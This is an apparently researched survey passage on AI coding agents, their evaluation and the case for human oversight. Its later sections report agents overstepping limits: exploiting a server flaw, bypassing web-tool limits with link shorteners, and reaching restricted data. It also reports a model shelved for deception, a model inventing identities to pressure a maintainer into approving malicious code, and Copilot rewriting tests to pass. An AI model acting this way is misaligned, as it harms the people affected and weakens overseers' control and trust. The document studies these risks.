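In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Code reviewers do something similar when they judge someone else's reasons for a design. METR (2026) had already included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments among its five tests of Opus 5.5 in September.

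### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. For each task it used a rubric, a list of the standards it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means Epoch would be willing to automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the standards on average. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

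The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An automatic check could have confirmed that the experiment ran and that the 22% was correct, but to spot the mistake, somebody had to ask whether the result made sense.

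Epoch repeated the exercise after the November releases. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of AI benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

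A model can meet 82% of the standards and still complete no task, for the same reason that small errors add up over a long task. If a rubric had 20 items and the model had an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. It would need a nearly 97% chance on each item to have an even chance of meeting them all.

Epoch's choice of tasks also lowers the scores. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks means the rest will always look hard for AI. The staff also judged the work by their own standards, and another employer might accept a plainer graphic or a rougher plan.

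### AI reviewers and rubric graders

Another model might catch what the tests miss. An AI reviewer reads a change and comments on it or rejects it, much as a maintainer would. A rubric grader scores work against a written list of standards, and companies can use its scores to train other models.

Many of the problems METR's staff found are visible in the change itself. A reviewer with the project's rules can see whether the agent added tests, wrote documentation and followed the formatting. If the agent is told that documentation is missing, it can usually add it. A reviewer could also find the impossible check in the emoji function, because the lines that make it impossible are right above it.

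Problems that depend on something outside the change are harder to catch. A reviewer that reads only the new code can't tell that another folder already contains a function for the same job. When the agent in the earlier example swaps the search tool's parser and starts deleting comments, the reviewer sees an agent removing an external library, as the user asked. To catch the problem, it would need the reason for using the old parser, which nobody wrote down. A reviewer that receives the same request as the agent may also misread it the same way and approve removing every comparison of a value with itself.

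Models may also rate their own work too highly. Hong found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. The work being judged was research, and the bias may be weaker in code review, where a reviewer can run the program and look for faults. But the finding is a reason not to let an agent decide alone whether its own change is good enough.

Even a modest bias could undo much of an AI reviewer's value. Suppose maintainers would accept 50 of every 100 changes that pass the tests. If the reviewer lets through 40 of the 50 good changes and 10 of the 50 bad ones, the share of bad changes falls from a half to a fifth. If it favours the author's style and lets through 20 bad changes instead of 10, the share falls only to a third. These rates are invented, but a team can measure its own by having people check a sample of the changes the reviewer accepts and rejects.

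METR's merge study would be a good basis for such a test. Researchers could give AI reviewers the same 296 changes and compare their decisions with the maintainers', hiding each change's author in one round and naming the author in another. Perfect agreement would be an unreasonable standard, because the maintainers themselves rejected nearly a third of the changes their projects had once merged. A grader that learns from one maintainer's decisions will also learn some of that person's personal preferences.

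Using graders in training carries a further risk. METR warns that optimising for automatic scores may make models better at exploiting the scoring without making them equally useful in practice. A rubric grader that gives higher scores to longer documentation, for example, could teach models to write long documentation whether or not it helps anyone. However, AI checking shows signs of improving. OpenAI reports that flaws in evaluations have recently become easier to detect, and connects this with more capable models.

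### A lasting limit or a lag

Some people think AI models can pass tests without doing good work because training rewards them for passing tests. On this view, agents will keep improving fastest at tasks that a program can check. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in AI progress that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

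The other view is that work that is hard to check also improves, but later. METR raised this possibility in 2025, after seeing its agent make decent but incomplete progress on documentation and code quality. If AI graders can judge such work reliably, companies can train models on the graders' scores, and the gap should close. The trend data don't strongly support either view.

| Measurement | Change over time | View it favours |
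|---|---|---|
| METR's ratings of evaluation design | From "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year | Lag |
| Epoch's tasks, Anthropic's best model | 65% in October, 82% in November | Lag |
| Epoch's tasks, OpenAI's best model | 65% in October, 65% in November | Limit |
| METR's merge study, 2024–2025 models | Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores | Limit |
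| Naam's comparison, June to October 2026 | OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's results | Limit |

The merge study's trend is fragile. Its standard error is 5.5 points a year, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR counted only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores. Test scores can't exceed 100%, so the gap will tend to narrow as models approach that limit, whichever view is right.

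Naam has more recent data, but they cover only a few months at one company. Employees may also give a better model harder tasks, in which case its success rate will understate how much it has improved.

Epoch's scores cover an even shorter period. If the tasks and standards stayed the same between the two rounds, Anthropic's gain of 17 points in a month is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what training can achieve. OpenAI's models gained nothing over the same month, so a new release evidently doesn't always bring progress on such work. Two scores from each company are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

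Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on tasks with checkable answers. But Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on the hard-to-score tasks. METR can say more about verifiable tasks, on which METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 after pre-release testing.

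Better graders would catch only some of what tests miss. A grader can learn general standards, such as avoiding duplicated code and documenting functions, because they apply to most projects. But the user's preferences determine whether the search tool should leave a deliberate comparison alone. If the user hasn't stated them, even a perfect grader or agent would need to get them from the user.

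## What happens where agents write most of the code

In some projects, agents now write all or nearly all of the code, while people decide what users need and how to divide the program. Engineers at OpenAI and Microsoft have described such projects. Companies choose which successes to publish, so these accounts can show that this way of working is possible, but not how often it fails. Independent studies cover more ordinary work, but the best of them used models from 2025 or earlier.

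### OpenAI's product without handwritten code

In late August 2025, a small team at OpenAI started a product in an empty repository, with a rule that people would write none of the code. Five months later, the repository contained about a million lines, and Codex had written all of them, including the tests and documentation. Hundreds of OpenAI employees used the product, which was still in beta. Ryan Lopopolo, one of the engineers, describes the project in OpenAI's *Harness Engineering*, which has the same title as the study of eleven agent systems.

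Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven. They merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. With a million lines of code in total, each pull request averaged about 670 lines, so each engineer would have had some 2,300 new lines to read per day. Lopopolo writes that people's capacity to check the work became the bottleneck.

The team therefore handed nearly all reviewing to agents. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it and revises it until they approve. People may review a pull request but don't have to. Few checks can block a merge, and when a test fails unpredictably, the team often runs it again later. Lopopolo admits that this would be irresponsible in a slower project, but argues that here waiting would waste more time than correcting mistakes later. This argument is easier to accept for an internal product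 than for one that handles customers' money, where fixing the code doesn't undo a wrong payment.

Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools. Whenever Codex failed, the engineers asked what it was missing and had Codex build it. They enabled Codex to start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it in a browser and read its logs. Codex can now reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, fix it and record a second video of the working version. Single runs regularly last more than six hours.

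### Automatic rules for the architecture

The engineers chose a strict architecture early on. Each area of the product, such as settings, has six layers, from data types to screens. Code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Every area uses shared services, such as login, through a single interface.

Linters, programs that check code without running it, enforce these rules as well as naming conventions and a limit on file size. Codex wrote the linters, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the problem. An agent therefore gets the relevant instruction when it breaks a rule, and doesn't have to remember it from a file it read hours earlier.

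The team had first tried putting everything in one large instruction file, which took up space the agents needed for the task and quickly went out of date. The current file has about 100 lines and mainly points to a folder of design documents, plans and records of decisions. Automatic checks confirm that the documents link to one another correctly, and an agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code. If the engineers settle a design question in a chat, they have to add the answer to the repository, because the agents can't see it anywhere else.

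Lopopolo says companies usually put off such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers. The rules only enforce boundaries that somebody has already chosen, so a linter couldn't determine whether a meeting-room booking belongs to a person or a team.

The rules didn't prevent the code from getting worse. Codex copied patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop" but still couldn't keep up with the agents. They then wrote down principles, such as using shared helper functions instead of writing new ones. Background agents now look for code that breaks these principles and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

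A real product has shown decay similar to the erosion and verbosity that benchmarks measure, and regular cleaning has apparently kept it manageable for five months. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how the architecture will hold up over years. He estimates the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built a version by hand to compare. He also says the product breaks and gets fixed, but doesn't say how many times.

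### OpenAI's advertising product

OpenAI also used agents to build the system that sells advertising in ChatGPT. At QCon in November 2026, the engineer Brian Yang described it as a product with no human-written code, according to InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026). In under six weeks, it reached more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, which is what it would bring in over a year at the current rate.

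In Yang's abstract for the talk (QCon, 2026), people are responsible for the purpose of the work, the architecture, the constraints and the decision to release. Agents write the code, check it and try again when a check fails. According to InfoQ, the team also used several layers of tests, reviewed pull requests in batches and ran agents in sandboxes, closed environments that limit the damage a mistake can do. The risks Yang listed included "slop", which Lopopolo also mentioned, and unsafe actions by agents. Yang advised other teams to adopt the method gradually.

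Yang's main example was reducing the delay on a complicated request. The agent measures how long the request takes, then looks for the slow parts and tries changes. It keeps a change only if the benchmark improves and the regression tests still pass. Work like this suits agents because a benchmark can score every attempt. Two architectures can rarely be compared this way, which may be why Yang leaves that choice to people.

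The revenue is weak evidence about the code, because ChatGPT's enormous audience would attract advertisers even if the software behind the sales was hard to change.

### Microsoft's Copilot Cowork

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork carries out multi-step office tasks. In *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026), the engineer Bas Brekelmans says a small team took it from an empty repository in January to a worldwide release in about four and a half months, with agents writing most of the code. The team then moved the runtime, which executes the tasks, from Python to Rust while customers were using it.

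On 21 October 2026, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into the product's backend. That is about 135 per engineer, or less than four minutes for each pull request in an eight-hour day. Automatic checks and agent reviewers examined all of them. The engineers didn't try to read every change and concentrated on those that were risky or affected the running service, and on cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed.

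The engineers also wrote the specifications and set the architecture and the security boundaries. As Brekelmans puts it, agents could propose changes but "could not decide what was allowed to happen".

Sending agents' disagreements to engineers uses the engineers' time efficiently, but if all the agents make the same mistake, an engineer may never see it unless the change also counts as risky.

Most of the problems Brekelmans reports were in the team's own process. Every few weeks the agents got better, some part of the process stopped working, and the team had to change it. The team's current practices include testing the checks themselves, organizing the code so that agents can work on it in parallel, and limiting how long automated loops may run.

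The number of pull requests shows how fast the team can merge but is a poor measure of how much the product improved. Lin considered most of the commits in Cursor's old SQLite run busywork. Brekelmans doesn't suggest that other teams try to match his team's count.

### Moving a program to another language

GitHub also used agents to move the runtime of its Copilot coding agent, a separate product from Copilot Cowork, from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team replaced the code gradually, using an interface that lets JavaScript and TypeScript programs call code written in other languages. Old and new parts could so run together, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. Stephen Toub, who led the work, argues in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to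 Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that GitHub could not have afforded the rewrite before agents.

GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer, Toub, and a team of agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. The agents used about $120,000 worth of tokens. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime was three to six times as fast as the old one when running as a separate program. Nobody read all 800,000 lines, which arrived in 128 pull requests averaging more than 6,000 lines each.

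Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, went through a similar change in a pull request that added more than a million lines. Willison (2026) asks how anyone can responsibly merge so much code from a language model. Bun's developers relied on a test suite with a million checks and on agents that reviewed the code for faults. When something went wrong, the developers corrected the process that generated the code instead of editing the code by hand. At normal prices the work would have cost about $165,000. Anthropic's Claude Code switched to the new version in June 2026. It started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change for nearly a month.

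Rewriting a program is easier to check than designing one, because the old version already determines what the new one should do. Bun's tests didn't depend on the language, so they could check both versions. A rewrite can also keep the old program's division into parts, at least at first. These projects show that agents can complete a huge amount of connected work without breaking a product, but they provide much less evidence that agents can choose an architecture for a new one.

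### How much code people still read

Cursor's usage figures suggest that many developers have stopped checking the code agents write. Gergely Orosz reports in *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor*, an issue of his newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, that the share of Cursor users who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to about 40% within a month in 2026. The rise coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

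This figure is a share of developers, although Orosz's heading refers to almost half of AI changes. The share of code could be different, because some developers produce far more than others. The median user generates about 700 lines a week, a user at the 90th percentile about 9,000, and the top 1% between 30,000 and 40,000. To read 35,000 lines in a 40-hour week, a developer would have to read about 15 lines a minute without a break. If the heaviest users are the ones who have stopped checking, developers commit far more than 40% of the code without reading it.

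However, many teams still require commits to go through a pull request, where a colleague may read them, so the figure is an upper limit on how many of these developers merge code that nobody has read. It also comes from a company that sells coding agents and covers only its own customers.

Where people still review everything that matters, reviewing takes more of their time. Microsoft (2026) says its manual review processes are breaking under a flood of pull requests. The team behind .NET, Microsoft's platform for running programs, has used a coding agent in its main repository for ten months and insists that its members remain fully responsible for whatever they release. Microsoft reports that the agent opened 878 pull requests and that the team had merged 535 of them (61%).

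According to daily.dev's summary of the .NET team's findings, the agent's success rate was 84.7% for removing or tidying code and 54.5% for improving performance. It handled well-defined mechanical jobs well but had trouble with architectural judgment, and the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing it.

Success also rose from 41.7% to about 71% after the team gave the agent proper instructions for setting up the project. That is a much larger benefit than Gloaguen and colleagues found for instruction files. Setup instructions may matter more than general descriptions, since an agent that can't build a program can't test it either. But the two figures come from earlier and later work, so better models or a better choice of tasks could account for some of the improvement.

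### When agents change the tests

When people don't read the code, they rely more on the tests, and agents can change those too. An engineer at GitHub noticed that Copilot was "happily updating tests" to fit its new code when it should have left them alone. A test that changes together with the code can't detect a regression. GitHub's *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science* (2026) describes the remedy, a set of tests that only people can update.

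The .NET team had a related problem with new tests. About two-thirds of the lines its agent added were test code, and daily.dev notes that such tests may treat wrong behaviour as correct. For example, an agent could run the search tool after the parser swap, see that a repair has removed a comment, and write a test that passes only if the comment is gone. Fixing the bug would then make the test fail. A large number of tests is therefore less reassuring when the same agent wrote both the tests and the code.

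Neither account links these faults to an outage or to harm to customers. Both accounts are evidence of ways checking can fail, but they would be far more informative if companies reported how many faults reached users and how many of those came from changes no person had read.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Open-source code is public, so researchers can study it whether or not a project's owners want to publicise the results. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. The study identified these projects by their Cursor configuration files and dated each adoption to the first commit containing one.

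The comparison group was 1,380 projects that didn't adopt Cursor but had the same main language and similar activity in the preceding months. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares how much the adopters changed with how much they would have changed if they had followed the same trend as the other projects. For example, if complexity grew by 60% in projects that adopted Cursor and by 13% in similar projects that didn't, the estimated effect of Cursor would be 1.60 / 1.13 − 1, or about 42%.

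The table gives the actual estimates, averaged over the months after adoption. The ranges follow from the standard errors in the paper.

| Measure | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +4% to +58% |
| Warnings from automatic code analysis | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | −2% to +17% |
| Complexity | +42% | +27% to +57% |

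Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months, which the average for lines added doesn't show. The added warnings and cognitive complexity remained. Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow, here added up over the whole project. The estimates account for the number of lines, so the increase isn't simply a result of the projects getting bigger.

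In a second statistical model, He and colleagues found that projects that had accumulated more warnings and complexity went on to add fewer lines. This supports the idea that bad structure slows projects down, for which the benchmark results on erosion gave little evidence. These projects had at least five months of records after adoption, so a slowdown had more time to appear than in the benchmarks.

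Projects weren't assigned to Cursor at random, however. A team might adopt Cursor just as work starts on a big new feature. The code would then grow quickly for a month or two and end up more complex, even if Cursor made no difference. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption, but that can't rule out a change of plans at that point. A configuration file also shows only that somebody on the project tried Cursor, and the comparison projects may have used other AI tools.

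Most of the projects were small, and half had three contributors or fewer, so many probably had nobody to spare for the kind of review and cleanup that OpenAI's team describes. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) used a similar method to study agents that submit pull requests on their own. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. Coding was much faster at first in projects where an agent was the first AI tool visibly used. Projects that already used an AI code editor gained little speed or soon lost the gain, and their code quality also fell. The two studies covered different tools and dated adoption differently but found almost the same rise in complexity, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to Cursor.

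Careful management may reduce the damage. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links AI configuration files kept in the repository to a smaller decline in quality after a project adopts agents. But teams that write such files may also be more careful in other ways. Every project in the Cursor study had a configuration file, so having one is evidently not enough to prevent the damage.

### Timing developers with and without AI

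METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. The developers listed tasks in their own projects before starting, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one, so the result doesn't depend on who chooses to use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

The developers in the METR (2025) trial already knew their projects well, so an AI tool had less to offer them than it would offer a newcomer. METR's research on time horizons had recently shown AI improving rapidly, so it worried that some readers would wrongly conclude from the trial that AI was useless for programming.

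METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

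Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both ranges include no effect. METR regards the results as very weak evidence of how large the speedup was, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial for that reason. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

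Suppose a developer has three tasks that take ten hours each by hand and nine with AI, and a fourth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI would reduce the total from 50 hours to 29, a saving of 42%. If the developer kept the fourth task out of the trial, METR would measure a reduction from 30 hours to 27, or 10%. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

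METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long the task had taken them. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers using assumptions that deliberately favour AI, and estimated a speedup of 20%.

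METR is considering other designs. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from withholding any, but METR would learn less about their normal work. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but even more people might then refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.

All of these designs measure how long a task takes, but a developer can finish a task sooner by leaving code that is harder to change. To measure how much harder, researchers would have to assign whole projects to work with or without agents for many months, then time the same new changes in both. By late 2025, some developers were already turning down $50 an hour because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, so it would be hard to find teams willing to give it up entirely.

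## Whether human oversight of software will remain necessary

Even developers who refuse to work without agents still decide what the agents should build, and many still check the results. People give four reasons why this has to continue: agents lose track of the whole project, somebody has to decide what the software is for, somebody has to answer for what it does, and agents sometimes do things nobody authorised. Essays on the subject often treat these reasons as one, although they call for different kinds of oversight and only the first depends on how well agents coordinate their work.

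### Agents lose the big picture

Mastykarz makes a similar argument with his example of the button, where most of what a developer has to find out is outside the code. Ewerlöf adds that maintenance, reliability and security make up most of the cost of running software at scale. He argues that someone who understands the system has to fix it when the AI "inevitably fails".

This justifies human oversight only if people would keep track of a project better than agents do, and if that difference lasts. Current agents lose track of large projects, but it is less certain that people would do better. A developer who takes over a program after its original programmers have left is in the position of Naur's group B. Someone who has directed agents for a year without reading their code may never have had a theory of the program. People's main advantage is knowledge from customers and colleagues, which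 agents can also use once somebody writes it down.

The argument for human oversight fails once agents keep to a design as well as the people who would supervise them, even if both make mistakes. It also fails if one agent can reliably keep track of the project for all the others, which is the job Cursor gives its planners.

Naur's best reply would be that nobody can write down a theory of a program, so an agent that works from text can't acquire one. But he defined the theory by what it lets a person do with the program. An agent that could reliably do the same things would have what a project needs, whether or not it had a theory in Naur's sense. Researchers could test whether agents can do this by giving them and experienced developers the same unfamiliar program and the same year's worth of changes.

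### Somebody has to decide what the software is for

Yang at OpenAI and Brekelmans at Microsoft both describe projects in which agents write the code and people keep control of its purpose. The usual reason is that a program can be flawless and still not be what anyone wanted. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) similarly argues that reliability ultimately depends on whether the code produces the outcome the user wanted, even if the request is vague or the outcome is hard to measure.

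An agent could get around much of this by asking. For the meeting rooms, it could interview the staff, build both versions and measure which one people use more. But the finance department may want bookings to belong to teams so it can charge them for rooms, while employees want to keep their bookings when they change teams. The company has to decide how much weight to give each group, and data about them can't settle that. It could tell the agent to do whatever most employees prefer, but it would then be deciding against the finance department itself.

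People could delegate even these choices and be content with the results, as they already do with small ones such as the colour of a button. The argument therefore doesn't show how many decisions people have to make. People made very few for the first formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The people who decide also don't have to be programmers. Better agents would ask fewer and more useful questions, but somebody would still have to answer them.

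### Somebody has to answer for it

Ewerlöf makes the most direct argument for human oversight. Nobody can fine or imprison an AI, so a person has to be accountable for what it does, and he holds that people can't be responsible for something they don't understand. He has in mind fields such as healthcare, finance and aviation, where a mistake can lose money or kill people. He thinks the amount of code people need to understand depends on how much risk they can accept. They can accept more if few people use the software, a failure can't spread, and somebody would notice it quickly.

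A person can be accountable for software without understanding its code. The head of an airline, for example, answers for the software in its aircraft without having read any of it. People expect her to have good evidence that the software is safe, and that evidence can come from tests and independent inspections.

The reply is that the airline's head relies on engineers who do understand the software and can lose their jobs or licences. If agents replace those engineers, she may have nobody to rely on who both understands the code and has something to lose, however capable the agents are.

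But the argument rests on laws and institutions, which can change. A government could let companies sell software that no person has read if they buy insurance and pass an outside inspection. Some person or company would still be liable, but hardly anyone would have to understand the code. Accountability also doesn't prevent faults by itself. An engineer who approves 135 pull requests in a day may be formally responsible for all of them, but can't have examined them carefully.

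### Agents may do what nobody authorised

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude went beyond what it should have done. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and accessed data restricted by a fee or an access token. It also used link shorteners to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact and considers the cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

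In most of these cases, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026). Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of these cases, but people give agents vague tasks every day. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring worked.

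In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model intended to do more complex tasks with less human assistance (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked for without checking with them.

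These faults differ from losing the big picture, because an agent that finds a way around a fee is still pursuing its goal. An agent that can work for days will run into more obstacles and may know more ways around them, so progress on long tasks could make the problem worse. Even rare faults are likely to occur in a large team of agents. If agents overstepped once in every 100,000 tool calls, a thousand agents making 500 calls each would do so about five times.

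The argument would weaken if training taught agents to stop and ask. OpenAI did release a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Technical limits can also reduce the need for oversight. An agent working on the search tool doesn't need the password to the company's customer records, and it can do less damage without it. But limits can have gaps, as the link-shortening case shows, and somebody has to decide what they should be.

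Developers seem to want this kind of control. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey on working with coding agents, they wanted agents' autonomy to be bounded, observable and reversible. Of the 175 who answered the relevant question, 66% wanted agents to be reliable, and 35% wanted to see what agents were doing and why. This oversight doesn't require reading the code, because people can set permissions and arrange backups before the work starts.

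### From "still struggle" to "will remain necessary"

How long people will have to keep track of the project for agents depends on how fast agents improve. Agents' time horizons, as measured by METR, double about every 3.6 months, and AI may be speeding up the research that produces better models.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining how much faster its models are improving. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that the models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

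The main published evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, though other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times. With models from all developers included, the estimate is 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

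A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out with a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) If computing power stays the same, progress in methods then grows with the square root of labour:

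increase in labour needed = (increase in the pace of new methods)²

Finding better methods two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that today's figure is perhaps ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Better models could then speed up work on their successors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's forecast that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

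These findings make it risky to assume that today's limits will last, but they come from the kind of task agents already do best. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to more complex work. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

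The coherence of AI-written software will probably improve more slowly than the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. It is easy to reward a model for passing tests but hard to reward it for a design whose benefits appear months later. Scores on SlopCodeBench have also risen much more slowly than scores on other coding benchmarks.

However, a training exercise can be shorter than the project it imitates. Chen and colleagues compressed months of development into at most 20 cycles, and a company could reward a model for code that survives such a series. Some improvement requires no training. A different prompt reduced the erosion in GPT-5.5's code, and Cursor redesigned its system so that the same models produced a database with much less code. Kinniment and colleagues also see progress on tasks that are hard to score.

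Any lag would last longer if AI improved more slowly at work inside companies than on benchmarks. Closing the 33-fold gap that Naam estimated at OpenAI takes about five doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, daily work would reach the current benchmark level in about a year and a half. At one doubling a year, it would take about five years, and benchmark performance would have risen much further by then. Naam's limited data fit the slower pace better.

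The evidence supports expecting coherence to lag, but it gives little support to the idea that AI systems will never achieve it. Anyone who argues that people will always be necessary therefore needs one of the other three reasons.

### Supervisors who lose the skill to supervise

If people have to supervise agents, they also have to be capable of it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied this problem in automated industrial plants. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave operators to watch the machines and take over when something goes wrong. But operators who seldom control the plant themselves get out of practice and know less about what it is doing when they have to step in. They also have to handle the situations that engineers could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge concluded that a more advanced control system may make the operator's contribution more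 crucial.

She also pointed out that even motivated people can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. Code review could have the same problem. If one change in 20 is bad, a reviewer who reads 30 changes a day will see one or two bad ones every day. If agents improve until only one in 1,000 is bad, the same reviewer will see one about every seven weeks, and may have stopped looking for them by then.

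*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that Bainbridge's evidence comes from industry and predates modern AI, so it applies to code review only by analogy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the analogy holds and cites studies of declining skill and excessive trust among people who use AI. Experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

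Direct evidence on programmers is recent. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that none of the 95 experiments in an earlier survey on how people understand code measured how well participants understood code they had written themselves. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) measured this in 54 students who built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent users scored much lower than the chatbot users on questions that asked them to recall their code and reason about it, even though they could review each change and read summaries of what the agent had done.

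The agent users did better on the original task, but most of that advantage disappeared when everyone had to extend the website without the agent. They were in a similar position to Bainbridge's operators, who have to take over when the machine fails. The test may exaggerate the harm in normal work, since a developer would usually still have the agent. Both groups used AI, so the experiment doesn't compare agents with programming by hand.

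Qiao, Shihab and Haque (2025) found in *Faster but Not Wiser* that students who used GitHub Copilot to change an existing program performed better but did not understand the code any better. Students who understood more went back to look at the code after writing some of it 4.7 times as often as those who understood less. Looking back may have helped them understand the code, or they may have done it more because they already knew what to look for.

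People may also not notice the extra effort of working with AI. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) measured how fast participants reacted to a signal while they were trying to understand code, a common way to test how much attention a task takes. Reactions were 11.2% slower with AI assistance and remained slower after the researchers took the AI away. The participants did not report a heavier load, and they did no better on a quiz about the code.

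These are mostly short experiments, several with students, so they can't show that professionals lose skills over years. But they give reason to doubt that approving an agent's changes keeps a person familiar with the program. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. A software team could similarly have its reviewers make some changes without agents. That would take time, and the benefit would be hard to see until an agent failed.

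Agents can also pressure the people who check them. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute and used them to press a real maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of harm. Requiring a person to approve every change gives less protection if an agent can pressure that person into approving.

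### The arithmetic of review

Even skilled reviewers have limited time. The number a team needs is:

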